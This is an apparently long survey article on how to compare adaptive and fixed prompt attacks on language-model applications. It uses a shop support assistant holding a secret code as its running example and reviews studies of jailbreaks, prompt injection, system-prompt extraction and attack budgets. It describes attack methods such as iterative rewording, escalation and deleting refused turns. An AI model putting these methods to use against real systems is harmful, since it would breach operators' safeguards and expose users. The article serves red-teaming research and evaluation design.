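# Adaptive versus fixed prompt attacks on language-model applications: what short tests show

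## What counts as an adaptive, a fixed or a direct attack

A prompt attack uses text that a large language model reads to try to make a program built on that model do something its operator or user has forbidden. The attacker may write every message beforehand, or may read the replies and adjust the next message. Testers want to know how much reading the replies helps an attacker who has only a few tries. Published results are hard to compare on this point, partly because researchers use "adaptive" to mean several different things.

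### The application and the ways into it

A language-model application can give its model text from four sources: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; the user's request; outside documents, such as emails or web pages; and the output of tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or to act. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts the model, carries out the action it selects and returns the result. Text from all these sources reaches the model as one input. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing such attacks, represents the model's response as a function of the instruction and the outside text joined end to end. Joining them does not by itself show which has authority over the other.

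Suppose an online shop uses an assistant to draft replies to support tickets. The system prompt contains a marked code, a harmless string of characters, and tells the assistant never to put it in a reply. The attacker tries to get the code into a reply, and a simple text search shows whether it is there. The assistant, with its system prompt, tools and filters, is the target. The task, the attacker's goal and the success rule together make a scenario, and the program, model or person that applies the rule is the judge. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) includes a similar case among its 21 scenarios, in which the attacker controls one support ticket and wins if a specific referral code appears in any drafted reply. With up to 15 tries per run, attackers won 8 of 15 runs against Claude Opus 4.6, 13 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In six of the other scenarios,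 no attack succeeded against any of the three models.

In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), a direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user. It is a jailbreak if it aims to get round restrictions on what the model may output, and a direct prompt injection if the user's instructions are combined with higher-trust ones such as the system prompt. A customer who types a message to extract the code is arguably doing both. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants instructions in a document that the application will later read. The user is often the victim. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking when the target is an agent.

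The boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection is disputed. The programmer and blogger Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, which defeats the model designer's wishes, from a prompt injection, which defeats the user's.

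In "direct injection" and "indirect injection", the first word describes how the prompt reaches the model. A direct prompt is a plain request for the forbidden result, with no disguise and no use of earlier replies. It can be delivered by indirect injection, as in Geng and colleagues' platform, where the "direct" attack places the bare malicious task inside a document.

### Seven ways to go after the code

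| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | What can change a later message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, once | Asks plainly for the code | There is no later message |
| Direct prompt, repeated | Sends the same plain request in several fresh sessions | Nothing |
| Fixed list | Sends a different prepared message in each fresh session | Nothing |
| Fixed multi-turn script | Sends prepared messages in order within one conversation | Nothing |
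| Adaptive across fresh attempts | Starts a new session each time, after reading earlier replies | Replies or scores from earlier sessions, which the target no longer has |
| Adaptive across turns | Continues one conversation, writing each message after the last reply | Replies that the target also still has before it |
| Attacker model trained on feedback | Uses a language model whose weights earlier attacks have adjusted | Past training and, in some designs, current replies |

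An attempt is one attack input that the attacker sends to the target in a fresh session and that the judge scores. A turn is one attacker message in a conversation that the target remembers.

Repeating an attack unchanged can make it succeed because a language model's output varies from run to run. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes a test in which staff tried prepared injections for five malicious tasks 25 times each, without changing the wording. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% over 25 tries. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some cases must have been far more resistant than the average suggests.

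An attacker using a fixed list sends different prompts instead of repeating the same one. The attack is still fixed if the attacker stops at the first success, because the replies affect only when the attacker stops, not what the attacker writes.

Many multi-turn attacks are not adaptive, although they are often assumed to be. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes static from interactive attackers. A static attacker generates the whole sequence of messages from the goal alone, before the conversation begins. An interactive attacker generates each message from the goal, the earlier messages, the target's replies and, optionally, scores for those replies. A static script sent to the support assistant would continue to its last message even if the code had appeared at the second turn.

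Whether earlier attempts stay in the target's input matters as much as whether the attacker remembers them. If each attempt starts a new conversation, a refusal uses up one try but doesn't appear in the target's later input. Within a single conversation, the refusal stays in the input, along with anything the assistant has already written that is useful to the attacker. Some attacks mix the two. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested their conversational attack by hand in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. When the model refused a question, they usually edited and resubmitted it, which removed the refusal from the conversation. If the chat service did not allow editing, they started again.

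A trained attacker gets much of its feedback before the test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) separates attacks that search over prompts with an unchanged attacker model from attacks that train the attacker model by reinforcement learning, which makes successful outputs more likely. In the first of two training stages, Feng and colleagues sampled 16 attack plans for each of 416 goals and ran them against a practice target, about 6,650 conversations in all. An attacker trained on feedback can still be fixed at test time. The predecessor of their system learned from scored replies and then wrote its entire plan in one go.

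### Propose, run, score, update

In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes a message, runs it against the target, scores the result and updates whatever will produce the next message. In the support scenario, the attacker might send a ticket, read a refusal, record a failure and write the next ticket with that refusal in mind. The update can change the text given to an attacker model, a pool of candidate messages or the attacker model's weights. Nasr and colleagues find a common four-step structure in attacks based on gradients (which need access to the model's internals), reinforcement learning, search and human effort.

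Three older methods show how attacks vary. PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses an attacker model to revise a prompt based on its full history of prompts, replies and scores. The target receives each prompt without any history. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) builds a tree of candidate prompts and removes weak branches. Crescendo, from Russinovich and colleagues, starts with a harmless question and escalates gradually over the conversation, building on the target's own replies.

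An attack with this loop may still send many of its prompts without feedback. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR as 30 parallel streams of at most three prompts each, for up to 90 calls to the target. The first prompt in each stream has no reply to draw on, so a third of the calls are made without feedback when every stream runs to full length, and each stream allows at most two revisions. PAIR's success rate therefore reflects wide sampling as well as learning from replies.

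The accuracy of the score also matters. A text search for the marked code makes almost no mistakes, but most jailbreak tests require a judgement about meaning. Chao and colleagues chose a classifier as judge because it raised few false alarms. On 100 hand-labelled examples, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators had identified and wrongly flagged 7% of the other examples. When the judge misses a success inside the loop, the attacker revises a prompt that had already worked.

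Attackers also get different amounts of feedback. The attacker in *AgentRedBench* (2026) receives the judge's verdict in words, and Nasr and colleagues gave theirs a detector's confidence score. A real outsider may see only the reply. If the shop's attacker does not know the code, an odd string in the reply could be the real code or something the model made up. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) addresses this problem for hidden system prompts. One of its attackers practises on system prompts that are already public, and another uses a second model to estimate whether a reply contains a leak.

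### Three meanings of "adaptive"

In the strict sense, an adaptive attack uses feedback, so later messages depend on the target's earlier replies or scores. Many security researchers instead use the term for an attack designed around a defence the attacker knows, which is more clearly called a defence-aware attack. A third meaning, usually combined with one of the others, is that the attacker uses more computation. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, define adaptive attackers as ones who change their strategy to counter a defence's design while using "considerable resources", a definition that combines knowledge of the defence with computation.

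An attacker's knowledge of the defense, feedback from earlier attempts and persistence don't always occur together. A former employee who has read the shop's filter rules can write a message and send it once, without any feedback. A stranger who rewords each refused ticket is using feedback without knowing the rules. A program that sends the same ticket a thousand times is persistent but uses neither knowledge nor feedback.

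CAISI uses the word in another way when it recommends that evaluations "be adaptive". Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the available user tasks, and then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, against 11% for the strongest existing one. The attackers had adapted to the model beforehand, so the 81% measures how well their finished attack carried over to new tasks. This is strong evidence that old attacks can make a new model look more secure than it is, but it tells us little about the value of reading replies during a short test.

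Other studies change several things at once. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared two attackers who show deceptive pop-ups to web-browsing agents. The non-adaptive attacker knew nothing about the defence and used one default page. The adaptive attacker had a description of the defence, saw its output after each try and could test up to ten versions of the page. Against SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, the non-adaptive attacker succeeded 15.9% of the time on one type of agent, and the adaptive attacker 80.6%. This should concern anyone relying on SnapGuard, but the study doesn't show how much of the increase came from knowledge of the defence, feedback or extra tries.

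The effect of knowing a defence's design is easier to isolate for MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time on a dummy task and looks for suspicious repeated actions. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% success with a heavy search that used feedback but no explicit knowledge of the defence, and 95% once the attacker also had its full design, a gain of 19 percentage points. It remains unclear how much of the 76% came from feedback and how much from the volume of search.

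A result about one meaning of "adaptive" may not hold for another. A defence that fails against someone who knows its rules may withstand ten rounds of blind rewording, and an attack that improves greatly over 200 attempts may have barely improved after five. To isolate the effect of feedback, a test needs a history-blind control, in which the same attacker makes the same number of attempts without seeing earlier attempts and replies.

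### Counting successes and effort

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios or runs in which the judge counts the attack as successful. ASR@k is the share in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. If s(i, n) is 1 when attempt n on scenario i succeeds and 0 otherwise, then for M scenarios

ASR@k = (1/M) × Σᵢ max[s(i, 1), …, s(i, k)].

If attacks succeed in two of ten scenarios on the first attempt and in three more by the fifth, ASR@1 is 20% and ASR@5 is 50%. The choice of k can therefore determine how vulnerable a target appears. Success rates against the three targets tested by Jain and colleagues were between 0% and 1% on the first attempt and between 7.9% and 16.8% over 15 attempts in the same runs. The extra attempts gave the attacker both more tries and more feedback, so the rise alone does not show that adaptation helped.

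Tests that use conversations also need a rule for which replies count. Feng and colleagues normally treat a whole conversation as one attempt and judge only the final reply, but they also report a version that counts a success at any of the first ten turns. If the support assistant reveals the code at turn three but is refusing again by turn seven, the attack fails under the first rule and succeeds under the second. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks testers to report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, any hidden signals the attacker receives, and what counts as success.

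The budget is the limit on what an attacker may use, measured in attempts, turns, calls to the target, calls to the attacker model, or tokens (the units of text that models process). Two attackers can match on one of these measures and differ widely on another. *SIR* (2026) compares two methods that each get ten runs against the target agent, but one of them goes through a series of inner iterations with a language model before every run. Reported turns can also understate how many an attacker used. For attackers that erase and replace a message, Feng and colleagues count only the turns left in the final conversation and omit the deleted ones.

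A test's horizon is the number of attempts or turns after which it stops. A short-horizon test stops after at most about 25. The ten page versions of Zhang and colleagues and the 15 attempts of Jain and colleagues are within that limit. PAIR's maximum of 90 calls is well above it, as are the 200 evaluations per case that *AttriGuard* (2026) allows an attacker who has both feedback and a description of the defence. In a campaign, the attacker makes hundreds of attempts or moves across many targets, and keeps a record of what worked.

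## When feedback should help: the theory

An attacker who never reads a reply can still succeed by trying often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 10%, five attempts give a 41% chance of success and fifteen give 79%. An attacker who studied every refusal, but whose next message still had a 10% chance of working, would do no better. Feedback helps only when a failed attempt carries information that leads the attacker to a better next message than the one already planned. (The formula also assumes the same p in every scenario, which is seldom true and causes trouble when testers extrapolate to longer campaigns.)

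Sending different messages does not by itself make feedback useful. *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2022) studies the best order for a series of tests, each with a cost and a known, independent chance of success. It cites a well-known result that, when one success is enough, the best strategy is to run the tests in increasing order of cost divided by chance of success, stopping at the first success. A tester can set that order beforehand, so there is "no benefit to adaptivity". If all attempts cost the same, the attacker should start with the message most likely to succeed and work down. Because the chances are independent, the failure of one message gives no information about the others, so the attacker has no reason to reorder them.

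### Eight framings, three attempts

Feedback becomes useful when the outcomes are related. Suppose the attacker on the shop's support assistant has a numbered list of eight framings, or ways of presenting the request for the code. Exactly one works, it works every time, and the attacker does not know which. The table gives the chance of success for four attackers. After each failure, the last attacker learns whether the working framing is earlier or later in the list.

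| Attempts allowed | Repeats one framing | Picks at random each time | Fixed list of different framings | Guided by "earlier" or "later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.330 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.656 | 1 | 1 |

The guided attacker starts with the fourth framing, moves to the second or sixth depending on the hint, and then splits the remaining framings. It finds the answer within three attempts in seven of the eight possible cases. All four attackers tie at one attempt because none has seen a reply yet. The guided attacker leads the fixed list by 50 percentage points at three and four attempts, but the list has caught up by eight.

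If the assistant gives the same refusal every time, an adaptive attacker can learn only which framings have failed. A fixed list already avoids repeating those, so both attackers have a 0.375 probability of success within three attempts, compared with 0.330 for an attacker who picks at random. An adaptive attacker who narrowly beats a random one may therefore have used the replies only to avoid repeating failed messages.

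How many attempts it takes for feedback to matter depends on the number of possible framings. With N framings, k attempts give the fixed list a k/N chance of success and the guided attacker a (2ᵏ − 1)/N chance, capped at 1. With 1,000 framings, the chances are 0.3% and 0.7% after three attempts, and 1% and 100% after ten. A three-attempt test of this target would therefore show almost none of the benefit from feedback that a ten-attempt test would show.

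### What a failure reveals

A refusal that explains which rule the assistant is applying gives an attacker more information than a standard sentence does, though neither tells the attacker how to change the prompt. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) uses image classifiers to show how much such differences can matter. The classifiers contain a backdoor, a planted flaw that makes them return a chosen label when a certain small pattern appears in the image. A searcher who does not know which classifier is in use submits candidate patterns, reads the labels and tries to find a pattern that triggers the backdoor.

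Hwang and Seok built two families of classifiers, FAST and SLOW. They matched the families so that each candidate pattern had the same success rate on corresponding classifiers and, across each family, drew each label equally often. The families differ only in which classifiers return which wrong label. In FAST, a wrong label can rule out about half of the main group of possible classifiers. In SLOW, an unlucky searcher rules out one at a time. With 12 possible classifiers, the best strategy needs three queries in the worst case for either family. With 48, it needs five for FAST and 15 for SLOW, but 47 for either if the searcher learns only whether each pattern worked.

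These figures come from a proof, and the classifiers that Hwang and Seok trained to match it gave the predicted label on all 6,048 checks. The setting is much simpler than a prompt attack, since the searcher has a complete list of the possible classifiers and the same query always gets the same answer. Still, the result shows that testers cannot work out how much an attacker would gain by adapting, even if they know the exact success rate of each prompt, because the gain also depends on what the failures reveal.

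### Bits per reply

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to quantify what a reply reveals. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property of the target, such as the text of its system prompt or whether an instruction will produce a harmful answer. They measure the mutual information between that property and everything the attacker sees in one reply, which is the average number of bits by which the reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The attacker with eight framings starts with three bits of uncertainty. Trying the fourth framing yields about 1.4 bits on average if a failed attempt returns "earlier" or "later", and about 0.5 if it returns a standard refusal.

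Each reply can add only so much, so an attacker who needs a certain total must send enough queries to collect it. Kaneko and Baldwin give the minimum as

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I,

where N is the number of queries, ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the most information that any single query can reveal. For a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires at least five queries at one bit per reply, 44 at a tenth of a bit and 433 at a hundredth. Doubling the information in each reply halves the number of queries. The limit is meant to cover adaptive attackers too, however cleverly they choose their messages.

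The formula's numerator, log₂(1/ε), is not always right. If the hidden property is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question and one reply settles it, that reply reveals one bit. The formula then gives five queries for a 5% chance of failure, although one is enough. The numerator suits noisy replies, where the attacker has to build up evidence before being confident. The inverse relation between queries and information is more reliable, because it follows from adding up what the replies reveal.

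To test that relation, Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models in three ways: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that they had trained the models to forget. The adaptive attacks were PAIR and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which changes a string of added tokens piece by piece to make compliance more likely. The non-adaptive attack paraphrased a starting instruction until a version worked. They plotted the number of queries against the bits per reply, both on logarithmic scales, where the theory predicts a slope of −1. The average slopes for the seven models ran from −1.03 to −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the non-adaptive one, which gained little from more informative replies because it did not use them.

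Adaptive attacks needed far fewer queries when the application displayed more than its answer. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Operators therefore have good reason to think carefully before exposing either one.

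The experiment is weaker evidence for the value of feedback itself. PAIR and GCG use replies and paraphrasing does not, but they also write messages differently, so the difference in slopes cannot be attributed to feedback alone. Kaneko and Baldwin also stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, which limits what they could observe about the slowest ones. For jailbreaks, the "hidden property" is whether the reply is harmful, so the measured information depends partly on how often attacks succeed, which would affect the number of queries anyway. Even a few dozen queries is more than a short-horizon test allows, so the results give little direct evidence about the first ten attempts.

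### The adaptivity gap

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, the study of planning under uncertainty, use a more general measure of the value of feedback, called the adaptivity gap. It is the largest ratio, over all problems of a given type, between the expected result of the best adaptive plan and that of the best fixed plan. A gap of 1 means that feedback never helps with problems of that type.

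Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, prove that for one broad type of problem the gap is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so some fixed plan always achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan would. The proof requires the outcomes of different choices to be independent, and the objective to be monotone (an extra choice never makes things worse) and submodular (each choice adds less the more the planner already has).

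One of their examples carries over easily to prompt attacks. An attacker has 100 scenarios and 10,000 attempts to divide among them, each with a 1% chance of success. The best fixed plan makes 100 attempts on each scenario and breaks about 63 of them. An adaptive attacker stops attacking a scenario once it is broken, uses the saved attempts on the rest, and breaks about 96. The whole gain comes from not wasting attempts on broken scenarios, since the attacker learns nothing about writing better messages. A test that gives every scenario its own budget would exclude that gain.

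The attacker with eight framings exceeds the limit, since 0.875 is 2.3 times 0.375. The limit does not apply there because the framings are not independent. Exactly one works, so a reply to one gives information about the rest. Prompt attacks could easily violate all three assumptions.

Independence fails whenever one message can reveal which other message will work. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an extreme case in which one choice has almost no value itself but identifies the single valuable item among n others. With two choices, the adaptive planner does at least n/2 times as well as any fixed plan. In the support scenario, the first choice would be a harmless question whose answer reveals which of the eight framings will work. An adaptive attacker would then always succeed within two attempts, while a fixed list of two framings would succeed 25% of the time.

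Monotonicity fails if attempts can do damage, for example by getting the attacker's account blocked. When Asadpour and Nazerzadeh add a penalty for each choice, the gap between adaptive and fixed plans can grow without limit, because an adaptive planner can stop at the first success while a fixed plan incurs the penalty for every choice on its list.

Diminishing returns do not hold when messages work only in combination. The early turns of a Crescendo conversation may achieve nothing alone but still make the last one succeed. Attacks on agents can be similar when the text must pass a filter, persuade the model and then trigger a tool. Hellerstein and colleagues study problems with several routes to success, where every step on a route has to work. An adaptive tester abandons a route at the first failed step, but a tester following a fixed order may keep testing the remaining steps on that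 route. For some sets of success probabilities, the best fixed order needs more tests than the best adaptive strategy, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) replaces independence with a looser condition, that the expected benefit of a choice never rises as the planner observes more. Under this condition, and if extra choices do no harm on average, a planner who always takes the option with the greatest expected benefit gets at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive plan. A simple attacker that revises one step at a time could therefore do nearly as well as any other. Golovin and Krause also show that without the condition, no efficient method can come close in general, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. The condition could fail if an attacker's first question is informative,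 because the answer makes the expected benefit of the right follow-up much higher.

Golovin and Krause also show that the gap depends on the planner's goal. Their condition holds in a search much like the one with "earlier" and "later", yet a fixed plan needs a number of steps proportional to n, the length of the list, while an adaptive plan needs about log n. The 1.58 limit applies to how much a planner can achieve in a fixed number of steps, not to how much longer a fixed plan may take to finish.

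### How feedback can hurt

In theory, the best adaptive attacker never does worse than the best fixed one, because it can always ignore the replies, but real attackers have no such guarantee. If the hints in the eight-framings example are correct with probability q, three guided attempts succeed with probability 0.125 + 0.25q + 0.5q². Perfect hints give 0.875, and hints no better than a coin toss give 0.375, the same as the fixed list. If the hints are right only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 0.245, which is worse than using the fixed list.

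Scores from a judge can mislead in this way. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, built a conversational attacker that normally keeps a turn only if it beats the best risk score so far. They found that low scores identified conversations that were unlikely to succeed, but differences among higher scores predicted little. Conversations that reached the top of the scale without succeeding later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was in the middle. Once a conversation had a very high score, almost no later turn could beat it, so the attacker used its remaining tries on messages it did not keep.

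Success can also narrow the search. In *CART* (2026), an early success could draw an adaptive attacker towards similar strategies. The training method in *Active Attacks* (2025) repeatedly strengthens the target against attacks that already work, so that the attacker has to find different ones. If each new message is a close variant of the last, the attacker is moving from the fixed-list column of the table towards the repetition column.

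Within a conversation, a failed attempt can also change the target's later behaviour. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), five-turn attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the first reply was a refusal. Harder requests are more likely to be refused at the start, so the refusal may not have caused the later failures. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using data from people who wrote stories with language models and re-sent prompts after a refusal. Re-sent prompts escaped refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the same one, among users who tried both.

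A controlled experiment suggests that the effect of an earlier refusal varies by model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either directly or after they had refused an unrelated request. The earlier refusal reduced compliance significantly on five models, by 12 to 31 percentage points, and raised it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, by 11 and 17 points. An earlier question that the model had answered normally also lowered compliance on all nine, so part of the reduction may come from having any previous turn. These were requests for opinions rather than attacks, so the results may not apply to attacks.

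Novikova and colleagues separated the attacker's memory from the target's. Their full system deletes a failed exchange from the conversation but keeps a note of why it failed, and it broke 51.1% of tasks within five runs of up to 20 queries each. The success rate was 35.6% when failed exchanges stayed in the conversation, and 36.1% when the system deleted them but the attacker also lost its record of them. Clearing the target's memory therefore helped little unless the attacker remembered what had gone wrong. An attacker who opens a fresh session for every attempt and keeps notes has both advantages.

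## How to make the comparison fair

Suppose a tester reports that an adaptive attacker got the marked code out of the shop's assistant in 60% of runs, and a fixed attack did so in 35%. The gap may come from feedback, but it may also come from extra attempts, a better first message, or a judge that makes more mistakes on one attacker's replies.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under stated conditions. The conditions cover the attacker's goals, resources and information, what counts as success, and how the tester combines several attempts into one result. Two ASRs support a comparison only if the quantities they estimate match and each estimate is accurate. Comparing mismatched ASRs is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old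 one. Adding patients would narrow the confidence intervals but would not make the comparison fair.

### Best of 392 against one

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% success for a method called generation exploitation and 31% for GCG on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples its words, without changing the request. For each request, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and judged that one. For GCG, which adds text to the request, they judged a single response to the last of 500 versions of that text. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would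 have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 versions succeeded.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. As temperature (the randomness of the output) increased, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose steadily. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave others a small chance where they had practically none before. For example, two scenarios with success rates of 40% and zero have the same average as two scenarios at 20% each, but after 49 tries, the attack will almost certainly have succeeded at least once in only one scenario of the first pair and in both of the second.

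In their third case, Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreaks with a direct prompt. Chu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful on a request if any of about 50 tries worked, but they sent each undisguised request only once. The best jailbreak reached 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 undisguised requests 50 times each and reached 83%, though under a different judge and at a temperature of 2.0, which an outsider attacking a finished application usually cannot set. Some of the requests were also barely forbidden. Of the ten about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of the policy in question, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A direct prompt will look as good as any attack if the target is allowed to grant the request. Even so, many of the 17 jailbreaks scored below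 60% on that model, so a study that omits the repeated direct prompt may credit an attack with successes that repetition alone would have achieved.

### What has to match

The table lists what a tester should hold equal between two attackers or, failing that, report for each.

| Item | How a difference can mislead |
|---|---|
| Attempts | One attacker has more chances to be lucky |
| Turns | One attacker's "attempt" is a ten-message conversation |
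| Calls to the target | One attacker practises on the target before the count starts |
| Calls to the attacker model | One attacker drafts and discards several messages for each one it sends |
| Tokens | One attacker works from a much longer prompt |
| Access to scores | One attacker sees the judge's verdict and the other sees only a refusal |
| Stopping rule | One attacker stops at its first success, while the judge sees only the other's final reply |
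| First message | One attacker starts from a polished template and the other from a plain request |
| Choice of the best attack | The tester picks one side's winner after seeing the results |

An attack's starting prompt can matter as much as the feedback used to improve it. *IterInject* (2026) tested prompt injections that an attacker improves over several rounds. On one measure, a good starting template succeeded 24.2% of the time without improvement, a plain starting prompt succeeded 18.3% of the time with improvement, and a good template with improvement succeeded 66.7% of the time. Comparing the improved template with a plain request would therefore measure the effect of the template as well as the feedback.

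The choice of attacker model can matter even more. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), tested an attack called ABJAttack, in which an assistant model helps to write the prompt. They changed only the assistant and kept the same target, judge and 100 harmful requests. The success rate was 27% with Qwen3-8B, 42% with GPT-5.2, 44% with GPT-4o-mini and 61% with Vicuna-13B, an older chat model with little training in refusal. GPT-5.2 refused to help with 14% of the requests, GPT-4o-mini with 12% and Vicuna-13B with none. This was one attack on one target, but it shows that two arms of an experiment need the same attacker model. Testers should also report how often that model refuses in each arm, because seeing a record of earlier attacks may make it refuse more often.

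### Equal effort, and a fair choice of winner

Attackers with equal budgets during a test can still have had very different amounts of preparation. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) compared five prompt layouts for models that grade answers. An attack written for one layout might fail on another only because nobody had adapted it, so they optimised attacks equally hard against every layout, using three attacker models, six searches per attacker and seven rounds per search. In each round, the attacker model proposed a text, received its success rate on 20 items and a few of the grader's outputs, and tried again.

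Presenting untrusted text as the result of a tool call was expected to protect the grader, but it clearly raised attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. Giving each search the same number of rounds only approximates equal pressure, since some searches found a very effective attack and others found nothing.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that an automated system raised an attacker's single-turn success from 20% to 26% by improving the attacker's instructions. If a tester tunes the adaptive attacker in this way but takes the fixed list from an old paper, some of the gap in success rates will reflect the tuning.

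Choosing the best attack text after seeing the scores adds another bias. Suppose seven texts each have a true success rate of 30%, and a tester tries each on 20 items. The highest of the seven scores will average about 44% by chance. Gros and Gleave avoided this bias by scoring the best text from each search on 60 items that the search had not used.

### Matching one budget can unbalance another

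*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target. It counted every response the attacker obtained, including refusals, blocked responses and any from a warm-up phase. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends randomly altered copies of the request without reading the replies. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N led after 100 calls (96.0% to 91.5%). Whether a tester concludes that feedback helps might therefore depend on how many calls the test allows.

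TAP begins with three starting points and creates three branches from each, so it may send up to nine prompts before it can use any reply. Its lead at five calls therefore probably comes more from using prompts written by a language model than from feedback.

Matching the attacks on target calls also left large differences in how many calls they made to an attacker model. In a further test on five targets, with at most 20 target calls per request, TAP made an average of 49.6 attacker-model calls, ReNeLLM made 18.7, and Best-of-N made none. ReNeLLM may rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending it. Matching the attacks on attacker-model calls instead would put no limit on Best-of-N.

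The simplest experiment on feedback has a similar problem with tokens. An adaptive attacker rereads all its earlier exchanges before each new attempt, so it rereads 14 on its fifteenth attempt and 105 over the whole run, while a history-blind attacker rereads none. If the tester matches tokens, the history-blind attacker gets more attempts, but if the tester matches attempts, the adaptive attacker uses far more computation. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) matched first on calls to the attacker model and then on tokens, counting each output token as three input tokens. Writing many prompts in parallel beat refining them for most of the attacker models tested.

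*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations across the target, attacker model and judge. With ten queries to Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded 97% of the time, and a set of eight templates, chosen at random, succeeded 94% of the time. PAIR needed about 1.7 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50% success. GCG needed about ten times as much as PAIR, because each of its steps tests 128 candidate changes on the target.

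No single budget is enough to make the comparison fair. For a short test of an application, it makes most sense to match attempts or target calls, because the operator can count them, limit them and suspend accounts that make too many. He and colleagues make a similar argument. The tester should then report other measures of effort separately, as *AdversariaLLM* (2025) does for queries, elapsed time and computation, with the effort of finding an attack kept apart from the effort of sampling replies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead includes effort in the score by giving less credit for successes that took more steps. This makes attacks easy to rank, but a curve of success against attempts shows more, including any point where the ranking changes.

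A common budget may make a method run differently from how its designers intended. For this reason, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's published settings and plots token use beside success. This approach suits a tester who wants to know how well published methods work, but it cannot show what feedback adds, because the methods differ in too many other ways.

### A ladder of control arms

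A tester can find out what feedback adds by starting with a plain request and giving the attacker one more advantage at a time. The table shows this method for the shop's assistant, with 15 attempts in every arm except the first.

| Arm | What the attacker does | What a gain over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, once | Asks plainly for the code | Starting point |
| Direct prompt, repeated | Sends the same request in 15 fresh sessions | Randomness in the target's replies |
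| Paraphrases | Rewords the plain request 15 times | Wording, without any disguise |
| Fixed list | Sends 15 different prepared attacks | Disguise and known techniques |
| History-blind control | Has an attacker model write 15 attacks, without sight of earlier ones | Attacks written by the model instead of stock ones |
| Another target's history | Also shows the attacker model a record of attempts on a different target | General lessons from attempts and replies |
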